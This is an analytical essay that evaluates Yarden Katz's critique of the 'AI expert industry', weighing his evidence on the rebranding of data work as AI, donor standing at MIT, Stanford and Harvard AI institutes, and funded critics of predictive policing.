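# Yarden Katz's critique of the AI expert industry and elite AI institutes

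## What Katz means by the "AI expert industry"

Yarden Katz, a computational biologist, once did research in artificial intelligence (AI) and later became a critic of the field. In *Artificial Whiteness* (2020), he argues that an "industry" of AI experts formed in universities, think tanks and the press during the 2010s, and that technology companies and billionaires paid for much of it. He says these experts adopted the companies' story that AI is a coherent, revolutionary force that someone must manage, which gave new appeal to business plans that predated the AI label.

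Katz earned his doctorate at MIT, according to a profile on me.sh, and then held a fellowship in systems biology at Harvard Medical School. The *Publications* page of his website lists early technical AI work, including a paper on Pellet, a program that draws logical conclusions from structured web data, followed by many biology papers and then mainly criticism of science and computing. While at Harvard, he described his scientific interests on the publisher PeerJ's site as lying between AI and biology. In 2016–17 he also held an unpaid fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, one of the institutes he criticises. *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), the preprint in which he first set out the argument, lists the center under his name. He is now an assistant professor of American culture and digital studies at the University of Michigan,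 according to Kirkus Reviews' notice of *L'Shleimut*, his 2026 book on Jewish radicalism and medicine. He still distrusts the term "AI", which appears in quotation marks in the title of a 2025 article listed on his University of Michigan page.

The book's wider thesis is that AI serves white supremacy, which Katz takes to be a system in which white people control most power and wealth, with whiteness as its ideology. He claims that AI does this by advancing imperial and capitalist projects, such as military programmes and mass incarceration. He also claims that AI has the same form as whiteness, in that both are hollow ideas that adapt easily. Who counts as "white" has shifted over the centuries with the needs of the powerful, and what counts as "AI" has shifted in a similar way. Katz's claim is about institutions, which separates it from research on how people picture machines. *People project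 a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports studies of that kind, in which participants in the United States, Japan and India tended to associate faceless AI systems with Whiteness.

The analogy is the weaker half of the thesis. Many labels, such as "innovation", are vague and adaptable, so sharing that trait does not by itself tie AI to race. But the argument about experts depends only on the vagueness, which Katz calls *nebulosity*, and some history supports him there. The computer scientist John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College and never explicitly defined it. When McCarthy won the Turing Award in 1971, the Association for Computing Machinery remarked that his best-known contribution was in marketing, "choosing a brand name for the field." Stafford Beer, who worked in the rival field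 of cybernetics, complained that AI researchers raised money from the Pentagon for the sort of work cyberneticians were already doing.

### Who belongs to the industry

Katz uses "AI expert industry" to mean the academics, policy analysts, journalists and institutes that reorganised their work around the label "AI" in the 2010s. He chose the word "industry" to capture how "many individuals, from distinct fields, organize around a new label." Copyright lawyers took up "AI and copyright", artists "AI and art", and defence intellectuals "AI and national security". Universities opened centres and degree programmes, and think tanks wrote policy papers. Katz calls this readiness to adapt one's work "entrepreneurial", in a sense he takes from critics of neoliberalism (roughly, the view that markets should be the model for the rest of social life). He means that people come to treat themselves as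 portfolios whose worth a market is always reassessing.

Members of the AI expert industry, as Katz describes it, take it for granted that "AI" names one coherent and powerful thing. Writing about AI cannot be enough to make someone a member, or Katz would be one himself. He concedes that he is "implicated in AI", and he published his preprint on the subject from inside one of the institutes, but he sees himself as different because he rejects that premise. He can therefore include people who criticise the companies, whom he calls "critical AI experts". He complains in a note that even historians and sociologists of technology who see themselves as opponents of the hype rarely examine the label or ask why it came back when it did.

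Katz's main example of refitting is Berkman Klein. In 2017, a fund set up by technology founders and foundations gave $7.6 million jointly to the center and the MIT Media Lab to study the "ethics and governance" of AI. Afterwards, Katz writes, the center "reoriented itself" and its scholars rebranded themselves as AI experts. He cites a Berkman Klein report on AI and human rights as one product of the new focus.

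Katz was a fellow at the center in 2016–17 and may well have seen some of this happen, but he gives the episode only one sentence. He names no scholar who switched to AI and does not compare the center's projects before and after the grant. Even that comparison would not settle the matter, because a center that studies the internet should change its subject when the internet changes, and a copyright lawyer who turns to AI might be chasing a grant or might have noticed a new legal problem. Which explanation is right depends a good deal on whether the "AI" label covered anything new, so Katz's account of the experts relies on a second claim, about the label itself.

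### The rebranding claim

Katz uses "rebranding" to describe how "AI" became a new name in the 2010s for work and business plans that had gone under "big data" or "machine learning". He starts by plotting yearly mentions of "big data" and "artificial intelligence" from 1980 to 2018, using Factiva, a database of news articles. One plot covers English-language media worldwide, and the other covers only the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Interest in AI was high in the mid-1980s and early 1990s, then dwindled, and rose sharply again from about 2013. In the preprint, where the counts stop at 2016, Katz adds that "AI" took off only after "big data" and "machine learning" were already popular.

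The counts date the surge well enough, but they can't establish what the word referred to. The timing fits a technical explanation about as well as a commercial one, because in the same years Google's subsidiary DeepMind built systems that learned Atari games and beat human champions at Go. To support the claim that the contents stayed the same, Katz needs cases where the name changed but little else did.

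Katz gives several examples of existing activities being relabelled as AI. The Global Big Data Conference, founded in 2013, became the Global Artificial Intelligence Conference within a few years. Its 2018 brochure promised "AI pioneers" from Google, Facebook, a cruise line and a sportswear company. In 2018 Google renamed its whole research division from "Google Research" to "Google AI", but made clear that its usual activities would continue. Katz also describes a journal article on recognising emotions from facial colour. The article never mentions AI and relies on a statistical technique from the early twentieth century, but press coverage presented the work as AI.

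The preprint has evidence that the book mostly leaves out, and some of it is better than the anecdotes. Katz lists eleven academics whom companies such as Google, Uber, Apple and Amazon hired to head AI laboratories, and counts each one's papers at NIPS, a conference that traditionally centred on machine learning. Geoffrey Hinton had 58, Zoubin Ghahramani 50 and Alex Smola 48. Katz also searched the conference's papers and found that the same community was using the term "artificial intelligence" more, with the share of papers mentioning it roughly doubling between 2005 and 2015. The statistician Michael I. Jordan, one of the community's leading figures, has similarly remarked that researchers in optimisation and statistics may be surprised to find themselves "suddenly called AI researchers."

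Katz's own history of the field complicates the idea that existing work was relabelled as AI. He reports that neural networks, the technique behind most of the 2010s excitement, got much of the press attention that AI received in the 1980s. For people like Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for decades, the label was partly a return to an old one. It was more clearly new for statisticians and for firms that had been selling data analysis.

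Katz also argues that the new name, "AI", temporarily drew attention away from surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed how the US National Security Agency conducted mass surveillance with the involvement of what Katz calls the platform companies (Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and similar firms). "Big data" then began to sound sinister, while "AI" suggested clever machines of the future and had no such associations. As an example, Katz cites a *New York Times* report of January 2014 on Google's purchase of DeepMind. The report does not connect AI or web search to surveillance, and it closes with a founder's remark about a superintelligent machine getting rid of humanity.

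Katz supports his claim about public attention with only one newspaper article, which is weak evidence, and he cites no company document or interview showing that anyone chose the label "AI" to divert attention. By his account, it became common sense in the years after Snowden that platform companies exploit their users' data, and the 2016 US election reinforced this view. "AI" spread fastest in those same years, so if the word was a distraction, it seems not to have been very effective. The more modest claim that "AI" gave companies a fresher way to describe centralised data collection is easier to accept, and it does not depend on the word having distracted anyone.

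### Kaplan and Tegmark on the economy

Katz uses two popular books as examples of what the industry produces. One is Jerry Kaplan's *Humans Need Not Apply* (2015), which is about the jobs that AI may destroy. In Katz's summary, Kaplan argues that society doesn't need to take from the wealthy, because the economy keeps growing and society can spread future gains more widely. He would do this through "free-market solutions" in the spirit of the economist Milton Friedman: lower taxes for corporations according to a new "objective" metric, and a restructured Social Security with more individual choice.

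Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, promises in *Life 3.0* (2017) that an AI-driven economy could end drudgery and produce an abundance of goods. He compares the machines to the slaves whose work gave the citizens of ancient Athens their leisure. He advises young people to pick careers that machines will not soon master, such as law, medicine or science. He attributes rising inequality mainly to technology, while noting that some on the left blame globalisation and tax cuts for the rich. Katz concludes that AI "serves as pretext for run-of-the-mill neoliberal ideology."

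Katz's treatment of Kaplan hardened between the 2017 version and the book. In 2017 he wrote that Kaplan "grants that economic inequality is an issue" before criticising the remedy. In the book he drops this concession and says that AI experts look for solutions that avoid redistribution, taxation and anything else that might threaten the accumulation of capital, with Kaplan as his first example. But even in Katz's summary, Kaplan's proposal works through the tax system and aims to distribute new wealth more broadly, so it is a proposal about distribution, even if a feeble one. How feeble it is depends on what the metric measures, which Katz never explains. A tax break for companies that many ordinary people own would be a different policy from a plain cut in corporate tax.

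Katz also leaves out any discussion of a basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone. An author's view of it would be the obvious test of whether someone who predicts mass unemployment is steering readers away from redistribution, but Katz's pages alone don't let readers apply that test to Kaplan or Tegmark. His quotations do support the narrower charge that Kaplan prefers sharing future growth to taking from present wealth, and that Tegmark gives economic policy a small part in explaining inequality.

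"Pretext" is a stronger word. It implies that the policy recommendations don't depend on the forecast about AI. Katz's best evidence for this is a 1986 essay in which the AI researcher Nils Nilsson described AI as a "mechanical slave" that would make everybody rich, warned against high taxes on automation and rejected redistribution as a response to unemployment. The essay is strikingly similar to Kaplan's work, but it predates the corporate money of the 2010s, which makes it harder to blame the genre on that money.

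### The claim against the AI of 2026

The rebranding claim combines two statements. The first is that people stretched the label "AI" to cover existing work, and the second is that technical progress does not explain why AI came back. The renamed conference and division, the journal article and Jordan's remark all support the first statement. Later progress cannot undo it, because what AI systems could do in 2026 did not make a sportswear company's data analysis in 2018 any more intelligent.

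The second statement is harder to defend. Katz says that the usual story (faster computers, larger data sets, better algorithms) "could never account for the social significance of AI", and that it doesn't even explain how people use the word, since so much "AI" involved none of these advances. But a boom based on real advances also attracts imitators. He correctly points out that enthusiasts told nearly the same story about neural networks in the late 1980s, but they may simply have been early. Katz quotes the computer scientist Seymour Papert on that earlier boom and builds on his position, which was more moderate than Katz's own. Papert thought that computing power clearly played some role and that a sociological explanation was also needed.

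Katz's confidence rested on his judgement, written in 2017, that the systems then called AI "aren't in danger of approaching human thought". One reason was that the Atari-playing system needed the equivalent of about 38 days of play, yet a person with two hours of practice could still beat it at games that required longer-term planning. Katz also ran Google's image-captioning system on a photograph of a Palestinian man lifting his shirt at a checkpoint to show an Israeli soldier that he was unarmed. The caption was "a group of people standing on top of a snow covered slope." His judgement of those systems was fair, but he went further and doubted whether the current vision of AI could ever be realised.

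Measurements from late 2026 count heavily against that doubt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's original plot, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human timings and found that the horizons could move by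 a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

The gains have come in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America also reported. Katz could fairly reply that time horizons do not measure what he found missing, a grasp of the social and historical situation in which people think. That reply defends his philosophical point about human thought, but it does little to support his denial, late in the book, that AI is a general-purpose technology, or his suggestion that experts who expected machines to take over skilled work were repeating a myth. The prospect Kaplan and Tegmark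 wrote about now looks much more serious than Katz allowed, whatever one thinks of their remedies.

The capabilities of 2026 models do not explain why newspapers, universities and conference organisers adopted the term "AI" in the years after 2013. Much of that adoption outpaced the technology. People were responding to early results, forecasts, each other and money. Katz does not measure how much each of these mattered, and a purely technical history would miss this altogether.

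Katz's point about who gained holds up best. Better algorithms do not determine who owns the laboratories, whom governments ask for advice, or whether a university builds its new centre around "AI" rather than "labour" or "surveillance". But technology is still part of the explanation, because the methods that worked needed enormous computing power and centralised data, and the platform companies had both. In the preprint, Katz himself calls this the common denominator of everything sold as AI. The technical and political explanations are therefore less opposed than he makes them sound, and real progress made the label more valuable to the companies best placed to claim it.

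## Elite institutes and the standing they give their donors

Katz's complaint about the new AI institutes is partly about what their donors get in return. The institutes speak of ethics and the common good, and he thinks this language covers for businesses that push people out of their homes and off their land. He never sets the argument out formally, but it needs roughly four premises:

1. The donor's business does serious harm.
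2. The institute presents the donor as a benefactor of "ethical AI".
3. The standing that the donor gains in this way helps the harmful business continue.
4. The institute's purpose is vague enough to make the arrangement possible.

In the chapter that makes this argument, Katz prefers to say that AI initiatives "sanction" and "mask" dispossession, rather than use the common phrase "laundering" a reputation. He did use "launder" when writing about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who gave money to MIT, in *Liberal outrage and white supremacy* (2019), a column he wrote with Grif Peterson for MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Sanctioning a business can simply mean approving of it in public, which a university can do without changing anything, whereas masking requires that someone notice less as a result.

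### MIT's college and the 2019 protest

Katz's most detailed example is MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing. In October 2018 MIT announced a $350 million gift from Stephen Schwarzman, the chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone, and named the college after him. In *MIT reshapes itself to shape the future*, MIT News promised 50 new faculty positions, a new building, and teaching and research on the ethics of computing. MIT's president, Rafael Reif, said MIT would help make sure that computing reshaped the world "for the good of all", and Schwarzman said the college's attention to ethics "matters enormously to me". MIT presented its donor more or less as Katz describes, but ethics was only part of the pitch. Schwarzman also wanted the United States to "remain competitive globally", and the announcement mentioned national security.

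Katz is careless with some details. He writes that MIT had raised $1 billion, but that was the target, and MIT had $650 million when it announced the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing. In his text, he dates MIT's celebration of the college to spring 2018, months before the announcement. His photograph and notes date it to February 2019, which matches the agenda the college published.

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, spoke at the celebration on 28 February, and Katz says some three hundred protesters assembled. An organiser told The Tech (*Protesters gather against College of Computing celebration*, 2019) that the crowd peaked at about 150 and that about 300 people came and went over an hour and a half. The Wellesley News also put the crowd at about 150, and The Huntington News' *Met by protesters, Kissinger speaks at MIT on AI* put it at around 100. The protesters called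 Kissinger a war criminal, accused Schwarzman of profiteering from the 2008 housing crisis and objected to MIT's defence research. Afterwards students took a large inflatable missile marked "complicit" to Reif's office.

Katz and 17 others signed *Celebrating war criminals at MIT's 'ethical' College of Computing* (The Tech, 2019), which called on MIT to cancel the event and apologise for inviting Kissinger. In the book, he attributes this call to a group of MIT students, faculty, staff and alumni, without mentioning there that he signed it.

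### How much harm Blackstone does

According to Katz, Blackstone buys buildings around the world, turns them into rental units that are often uninhabitable, raises the rents and evicts tenants who cannot pay. He cites the United Nations' housing adviser, Leilani Farha, who in March 2019 accused the company of contributing to a global housing crisis. In a reply that Katz leaves out, Blackstone said that it shared the concern about a shortage of housing in large cities, and that its money had added to the supply of well-managed rental homes.

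Both sides could be partly right, because a landlord can exploit a shortage it did not create. Settling the matter would require knowing whether Blackstone raises rents and evicts people more than other landlords in the same cities do, and Katz gives no such figures. He has stronger evidence that Blackstone fought rent control. The letter he signed in 2019 cites the millions the company spent opposing a California housing ballot measure.

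The Amazon case is less clear. Katz writes that "Blackstone-owned firms" develop ports and roads there and so help agribusiness take over land. His source is an August 2019 Intercept article about Hidrovias do Brasil, a shipping company that Blackstone partly owned. Blackstone answered that it did not have operating control and that the company's work had reduced carbon emissions by easing congestion. The emissions claim doesn't address the objection that cheaper transport makes it more profitable to clear forest, but the point about control does matter, because a part-owner bears less responsibility than Katz's phrase suggests.

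Katz is similarly imprecise about Saudi money. The 2019 letter describes a $20 billion Saudi government investment in Blackstone, but in the book he writes that Blackstone "manages the crown prince's assets". His evidence shows that reasonable people could object to honouring Schwarzman, but it doesn't support everything he says about the company.

### Whether the honours help the business

Even if the harms are as bad as Katz says, his argument depends on MIT's honours making some difference to them. His evidence for this is mostly timing. "As Schwarzman was being honored by MIT," he writes, Blackstone was continuing to displace people. This doesn't show that Blackstone would have evicted fewer tenants if MIT had turned the money down. Katz names no regulator who went easier on the company because of the college, no investor whom the gift reassured and no city that dropped a rent rule.

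Schwarzman, too, already had considerable standing in 2018. According to MIT's announcement, he had given $150 million to Yale and founded a scholarship programme in Beijing that had raised $578 million. Another gift may add little to such a reputation. It may even harm it, since MIT students who might never have thought about a private equity firm rallied against its chief executive. Katz reports in a note that a group at Oxford also protested against his £150 million gift there.

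These protests don't refute Katz, because the honours could annoy students and still impress politicians and investors, who matter more to Blackstone. But Katz has no evidence about what those politicians and investors came to believe.

A weaker version of the argument avoids the problem. When a university honours someone, it tells the public that this person deserves honour. If the person doesn't, the university has done something wrong, whether or not the honour affects rents. "Sanction" is the right verb for that, and anyone who accepts Katz's account of Blackstone should probably accept the conclusion. But Katz goes further at the end of the chapter, where he says that AI's progressive rhetoric and its association with abstract questions about the mind "served to distract from these tangible pursuits". That claim is true only if someone was actually distracted.

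The vagueness of "AI" also seems less important here than Katz makes it. Schwarzman's gift to Yale paid for a campus centre and the Beijing programme pays for scholarships, both clear purposes, so donors can evidently buy standing without a vague technology. At MIT, the vagueness meant that a single gift could be said to benefit everyone, from workers to the national security establishment. It also made the larger promises, such as making computing serve the good of all, much harder to check than the promise to fill 50 faculty positions.

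### Stanford's advisory council

Stanford launched its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) in March 2019. Fei-Fei Li, a former director of Stanford's AI laboratory, and John Etchemendy, a former provost, had conceived it in 2016 to "bring the humanities and social thinking into tech" (The Stanford Daily, *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling of new human-centered artificial*, 2019). Stanford was reportedly seeking more than $1 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2019). Katz objects that Google and the consulting firm McKinsey supplied money and advice, and that Stanford appointed Schwarzman to the advisory board.

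Katz is right about Schwarzman's appointment. Stanford HAI (2021), the institute's annual report for 2020, lists him among 25 members of the advisory council, along with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and senior people from Microsoft and Facebook. The institute's website also lists him (Stanford HAI, *Stephen Schwarzman*). Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was to be the council's first chair, according to Stanford HAI's launch announcement. Executives and investors dominate the 2020 list, but it also includes Mary Kay Henry, who then led one of the largest trade unions in the United States.

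Katz calls Schwarzman a "benefactor" of Stanford as well as MIT, but for Stanford he documents only the advisory seat. The seat does give Schwarzman some standing as someone worth consulting about AI. It is an odd position to give a property investor, and Katz can reasonably ask why tenants' groups did not get one.

Katz also counts seven company employees among HAI's first 19 distinguished fellows, five from Google and two from Microsoft. A later list, Stanford HAI's *Distinguished Fellows*, includes both Microsoft researchers, Susan Dumais and Eric Horvitz, and several people from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. It describes Geoffrey Hinton only as a professor at the University of Toronto, although he also worked for Google until 2023, so counting by job title can undercount company ties. Seven out of 19 is a large minority, but it is much better evidence of who was close to the institute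 than of whether the closeness improved anyone's reputation.

### The Harvard–MIT initiative, Berkeley and the land

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which paid for the Berkman Klein Center's change of focus, fits the argument less well. Its first round of grants gave $7.6 million to nine organisations, not just to Berkman Klein and the MIT Media Lab, as Katz says. The two centres got $5.9 million, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*, and the other seven organisations shared $1.7 million, according to the MIT Media Lab. But the two centres eventually received far more than Katz's figure, about $14.5 million of roughly $23 million awarded, according to an evaluation that the initiative's fiscal manager commissioned (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022).

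Most of the money came from technology fortunes. Hoffman gave $10 million, as did Luminate, a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's group. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation $1 million. Early announcements, including one from MIT News, reported a total of $27 million and also named the investor Jim Pallotta as a donor.

The way the fund was run deserves criticism. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* lists the fund's principals, who included Hoffman, Omidyar and the heads of the two centres that would receive most of the money. Tim Hwang, who directed the initiative, had worked on policy at Google. Hwang and the two centres then found most of the other grantees through their own networks. Etulain and colleagues say the process was meant to reflect a "Silicon Valley mindset" of quick, fairly informal decisions. The initiative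 closed in 2022, so by 2025–26 it no longer had grants or a governing committee to reform.

This is a good example of a conflict of interest but a poor one of a harmful business buying respectability, because Katz names nothing Hoffman, Omidyar or the two foundations did that was comparable to evicting tenants. He points instead to ties with the platform companies, and then to Harvard's own land, which is a separate issue.

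Katz reports that, by one estimate, Harvard had spent about one billion dollars on farmland and owned 300,000 hectares in Brazil's Cerrado region, next to the Amazon. His main source is a 2018 report by two campaigning groups, GRAIN and Rede Social de Justiça e Direitos Humanos. The report alleges that Harvard's subsidiaries bought land from *grileiros*, people who drive out indigenous communities and sell the land with fraudulent titles. One resident said that pesticides sprayed from planes had destroyed local crops. The complaint about secrecy also came from within Harvard, where a member of the Board of Overseers resigned in 2018 over the university's investments, partly because she thought they defied proper evaluation.

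But the farms have very little to do with AI. Harvard could have bought them without studying the ethics of algorithms, and Katz does not show that the AI grant kept anyone from hearing about them. He writes that "nebulosity and opacity" link the two activities, which means only that both are hard to examine. He treats a shared property as a connection, as he does with AI and whiteness.

Katz's treatment of Berkeley is even thinner. In a note, he lists its Center for Human-Compatible AI among the "similar initiatives", which extends his criticism to AI safety research (work on keeping advanced AI systems from acting against people's interests). He says the center began in 2016 with $5.5 million from a foundation that Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz created and from the Future of Life foundation, which Elon Musk had funded. He doesn't identify any harm that the center covers up or any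 honour that it gave its donors. The center does share the other institutes' belief that AI is powerful and needs managing. Katz regards this as the sponsors' story, but it could be true even if the sponsors paid for it.

### Dirty money and a hidden donor

According to Katz, a common liberal viewpoint in the academy defends such donations on the grounds that bad money does more good in a laboratory than in the donor's bank account. He replies that this treats the donor's business, and the university's, as peripheral, even though people, projects and technologies keep moving between universities, companies and governments. He thinks this movement makes the university's politics more uniform.

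Katz is right that a gift is seldom just a transfer of money, since the donor may get a building, a council seat or useful contacts. But he doesn't weigh these benefits against what the money achieved. The Harvard–MIT initiative also paid the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that worked on a New York City law about oversight of police surveillance. Etulain and colleagues, relying heavily on grantees' own accounts, report that one in four grantees linked explicit policy changes to their work. An opponent of surveillance should count some of this as good.

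Taking dirty money would be easiest to defend if the university gave the donor nothing in return. MIT tried roughly this with Epstein. *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020), by a law firm that MIT hired, lists ten gifts between 2002 and 2017, worth $850,000. All but $100,000 came after his 2008 conviction for sex offences, one of them involving a minor. Some of the money went to AI research. The first gift supported Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, and another $300,000 supported Joscha Bach, whom the Media Lab hired largely because Epstein subsidised the cost.

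In 2013 three MIT vice presidents who knew of Epstein's record agreed to accept his gifts to the Media Lab. They insisted that the donations stay small and unpublicised so he could not use them to launder his reputation or gain influence. Some people who advised the lab's director, Joi Ito, to take the money told him that society is better off when funds from "bad" sources go to good uses.

A hidden gift can't give a donor legitimacy among people who don't know about it, but MIT could not keep Epstein quiet about his. He flaunted his MIT ties online and in press releases while MIT recorded his gifts as anonymous, according to Associated Press' *Epstein gave $850,000 to MIT, visited 9 times, report finds*. Axios' *MIT investigation reveals Epstein-related loophole* (2020) reported that he also took credit for Media Lab donations from Bill Gates and the financier Leon Black. Gates's representatives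 denied that Epstein had anything to do with Gates's gift, and the investigators found no evidence that Epstein had arranged either donation. MIT never reassessed the arrangement when Epstein broke its terms, according to WBUR's *3 MIT Leaders Who Approved Jeffrey Epstein Donations Did 'Serious Damage'* (2020).

Secrecy also did not prevent Epstein from gaining standing privately among scientists. He visited MIT at least nine times between 2013 and 2017, mostly to see people at the Media Lab, and the scientists he met there knew who he was without a public announcement. He apparently wanted public standing as well. The Tech (2026) reported from newly released files that his 2014 trust named MIT as a possible beneficiary, with the money to go to a "Jeffrey E. Epstein Fund".

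The episode gives Katz some unexpected support. The three vice presidents took it for granted that if MIT publicised a gift, it would help the donor's reputation, and they made rules to prevent this. By contrast, MIT publicised Schwarzman's huge gift as widely as possible and named a college after him. Schwarzman was not a criminal, so MIT had no comparable reason to hide his gift, but it can hardly claim that such honours don't benefit the donor.

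Katz and Peterson wrote that Epstein used his ties to prestigious institutes and scientists to "launder a horrific sex trafficking operation". The investigators said only that he may have given money to launder his reputation. Neither account shows that MIT's association with Epstein delayed his 2019 arrest or made his crimes easier to commit.

Katz and Peterson were more interested in why Epstein's gifts caused an outcry when MIT's other alliances had not. MIT had hosted the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, in spring 2018 during his war in Yemen, and many of the people appalled by Epstein had said nothing about that visit or about Schwarzman. They blamed a "white supremacist logic" that treats the suffering of poor and non-white people as routine. A simpler explanation for the silence about Schwarzman is that Epstein had pleaded guilty to sex crimes, while Blackstone's conduct was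 mostly legal and its effects were disputed. The Saudi comparison is harder to dismiss because the deaths in Yemen were publicly known.

MIT started to look harder at some of its partners. In 2019 it proposed a review process that listed China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as "high risk", and the MIT Faculty Newsletter (2019) asked why the list left out companies such as Blackstone. After the Epstein investigation, when the Schwarzman College had been open for four months, Reif announced an interim process to review all relevant information before MIT accepted "any reasonably significant gift", according to MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein*.

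## Whether funded critics displace more radical ones

Katz thinks technology companies don't need to silence their critics, because they can fund some of them. He calls these funded critics "critical AI experts". They speak of ethics, bias and social justice but, he says, depend on the companies they criticise. His main examples are two New York research centres, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society. When he wrote, both had Microsoft's backing and ties to New York University (NYU). He thinks such experts crowd out people with more radical demands.

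Katz argues that funders of work on AI tend to favour people who already accept that AI is transforming society, since someone who thinks the label is empty has little to offer them. In his account, the experts who get the money focus on the software, asking whether an algorithm treats racial groups differently, and pay less attention to the police department or immigration agency that chose to use it. They therefore propose audits, impact assessments and cleaner data, all of which create work for experts. They also ally with activists, borrow the activists' language and weaken their demands. Katz calls this the absorption of dissent, a phrase he adapts from the scholar Dylan Rodríguez.

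The idea is part of a wider theory about charities. The activist collective INCITE! calls the system of foundations and nonprofits the "nonprofit industrial complex" and argues that it manages and tames dissent. This can happen without a conspiracy, because a group that needs its grant renewed may quietly drop a demand its funder dislikes, and groups that refuse to do so stay short of money.

Katz applies this critique to prisons and police. He coins "carceral-positive logic" for reasoning that uses the language of social justice yet accepts or enlarges the system of policing and prisons. A proposal to audit police software for racial bias would qualify, because Katz thinks it makes people feel better about policing and increases its funding. The term doesn't cover a politician's call for "law and order", which makes no progressive claim.

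Whether such displacement would matter depends largely on what one thinks the police are for. Katz follows the sociologist Alex Vitale, who traces American policing to slave patrols, strike-breaking and colonial expansion and argues that it still mainly manages inequality. On that view, making policing fairer is pointless. Someone who thinks a city needs some police, and that supervision makes them less dangerous, will see an audit as a modest gain. That person could still agree that funded experts displace abolitionists, but might not object to it.

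### Two reports on predictive policing

Katz's main evidence is a comparison of two reports on predictive policing, meaning software that forecasts where or by whom crime will be committed. In one of them, AI Now's *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Richardson, Schultz and Crawford studied thirteen American jurisdictions that had developed or used such software around the time that investigators or courts found corrupt, racially biased or illegal policing there. They examined whether police records from those periods could have reached the software. The records were available for use in the software in nine jurisdictions, and the evidence was inconclusive in the other four. They acknowledge that this does not show the records were used, and secrecy often prevented them from tracing what data had gone into a system.

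Their strongest case was Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by how likely they were to be involved in a shooting, based mostly on arrest records. In 2017, after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the city released data on 398,684 people. More than a third of them had never been arrested or recorded as a crime victim, and 56% of the city's Black men under thirty had a score. RAND researchers who evaluated an early version of the list found that it did not reduce gun violence.

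Richardson and colleagues called for independent audits, more openness, limits or bans on using data from periods of unlawful policing, and ways for the public to "know, assess, and reject such systems".

The other report came from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group whose organisers are mostly volunteers, many of them from heavily policed neighbourhoods. For *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018), its report on the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), the coalition surveyed 300 residents, held focus groups and obtained internal police documents, The Intercept (2018) reported. The documents described Operation LASER, in which analysts used software from the data-mining firm Palantir to score people and compile a list of "chronic offenders". Officers sent these people letters, visited their homes and looked for opportunities to stop them. A deputy chief told The Intercept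 that people came off the list if they weren't stopped, which was difficult because the list directed police attention to them.

In the survey, 76% of respondents said the police never stopped them, while 2% reported at least 11 stops a week. That 2% is only six of the 300 respondents, so the police documents are better evidence than the survey. Katz adds that the coalition also examined the software itself. It worked through the main equation behind PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts crime locations, and traced the underlying models from research on human foraging, through counterinsurgency in Iraq, to crime in Los Angeles.

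When the coalition asked residents what they needed, many named food, shelter, respect and places for children to play, and some called for abolishing the police state. The coalition itself supported abolition. In its opening lines, which the Community Resource Hub reprints, it refuses to seek more "transparency" or "oversight" for an institution it calls "inherently violent and flawed by design".

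### Whether Katz reads AI Now fairly

Katz is right about the practical difference. AI Now's researchers wanted to constrain police data systems, while the coalition wanted to abolish both the systems and the police. Richardson and colleagues accept that policing is about public safety and never propose abolition. Katz is also right that they object to Chicago's unlawful stops but not to stop-and-frisk in general.

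Katz is less fair about Richardson and colleagues' diagnosis. He says that their talk of "dirty data" suggests that clean predictive policing is possible, and he quotes Hamid Khan of the coalition, who thought AI Now was asking how to get cleaner data. But Richardson and colleagues spend much of their article arguing against that possibility. They write that there is no technical "fix" for crimes the police never recorded, and they doubt that any system relying on police data could be fair. Katz reports some of these doubts but leaves out the demand that the public be able to reject the systems. His reading does have some support in the article, which says that systems in these jurisdictions can't be trusted "without extensive independent auditing" and so implies that auditing might make them trustworthy.

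Khan also complained that arguments about data keep people from asking what counts as crime and who decides. Richardson and colleagues do raise those questions. They cite estimates that white-collar crime has affected about 49% of businesses and 25% of households, compared with about 1% for violent crime and 7% for property crime, and note that police and their software concentrate on violence and property. The comparison is rough, but it challenges which crimes police focus on, not just the quality of their data.

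Katz also gets some details wrong. He writes that all the departments were already under federal investigation, and says this creates the sense that the system can correct its own flaws. But the findings about Boston came from a study that the police department and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) commissioned, and those about New York came from a lawsuit. He also quotes the phrase "racially fraught", which Richardson and colleagues used in an earlier draft. In the published abstract they wrote "racially biased".

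The cases they cite also reflect badly on the system. New Orleans promised to reform its own police after one federal investigation and then needed a second. The sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, defied a court order and went on making racially biased stops. Katz could have objected that the authors still recommend federal investigations and court supervision after showing how often these fail. That would have been a stronger objection than his complaints about their tone.

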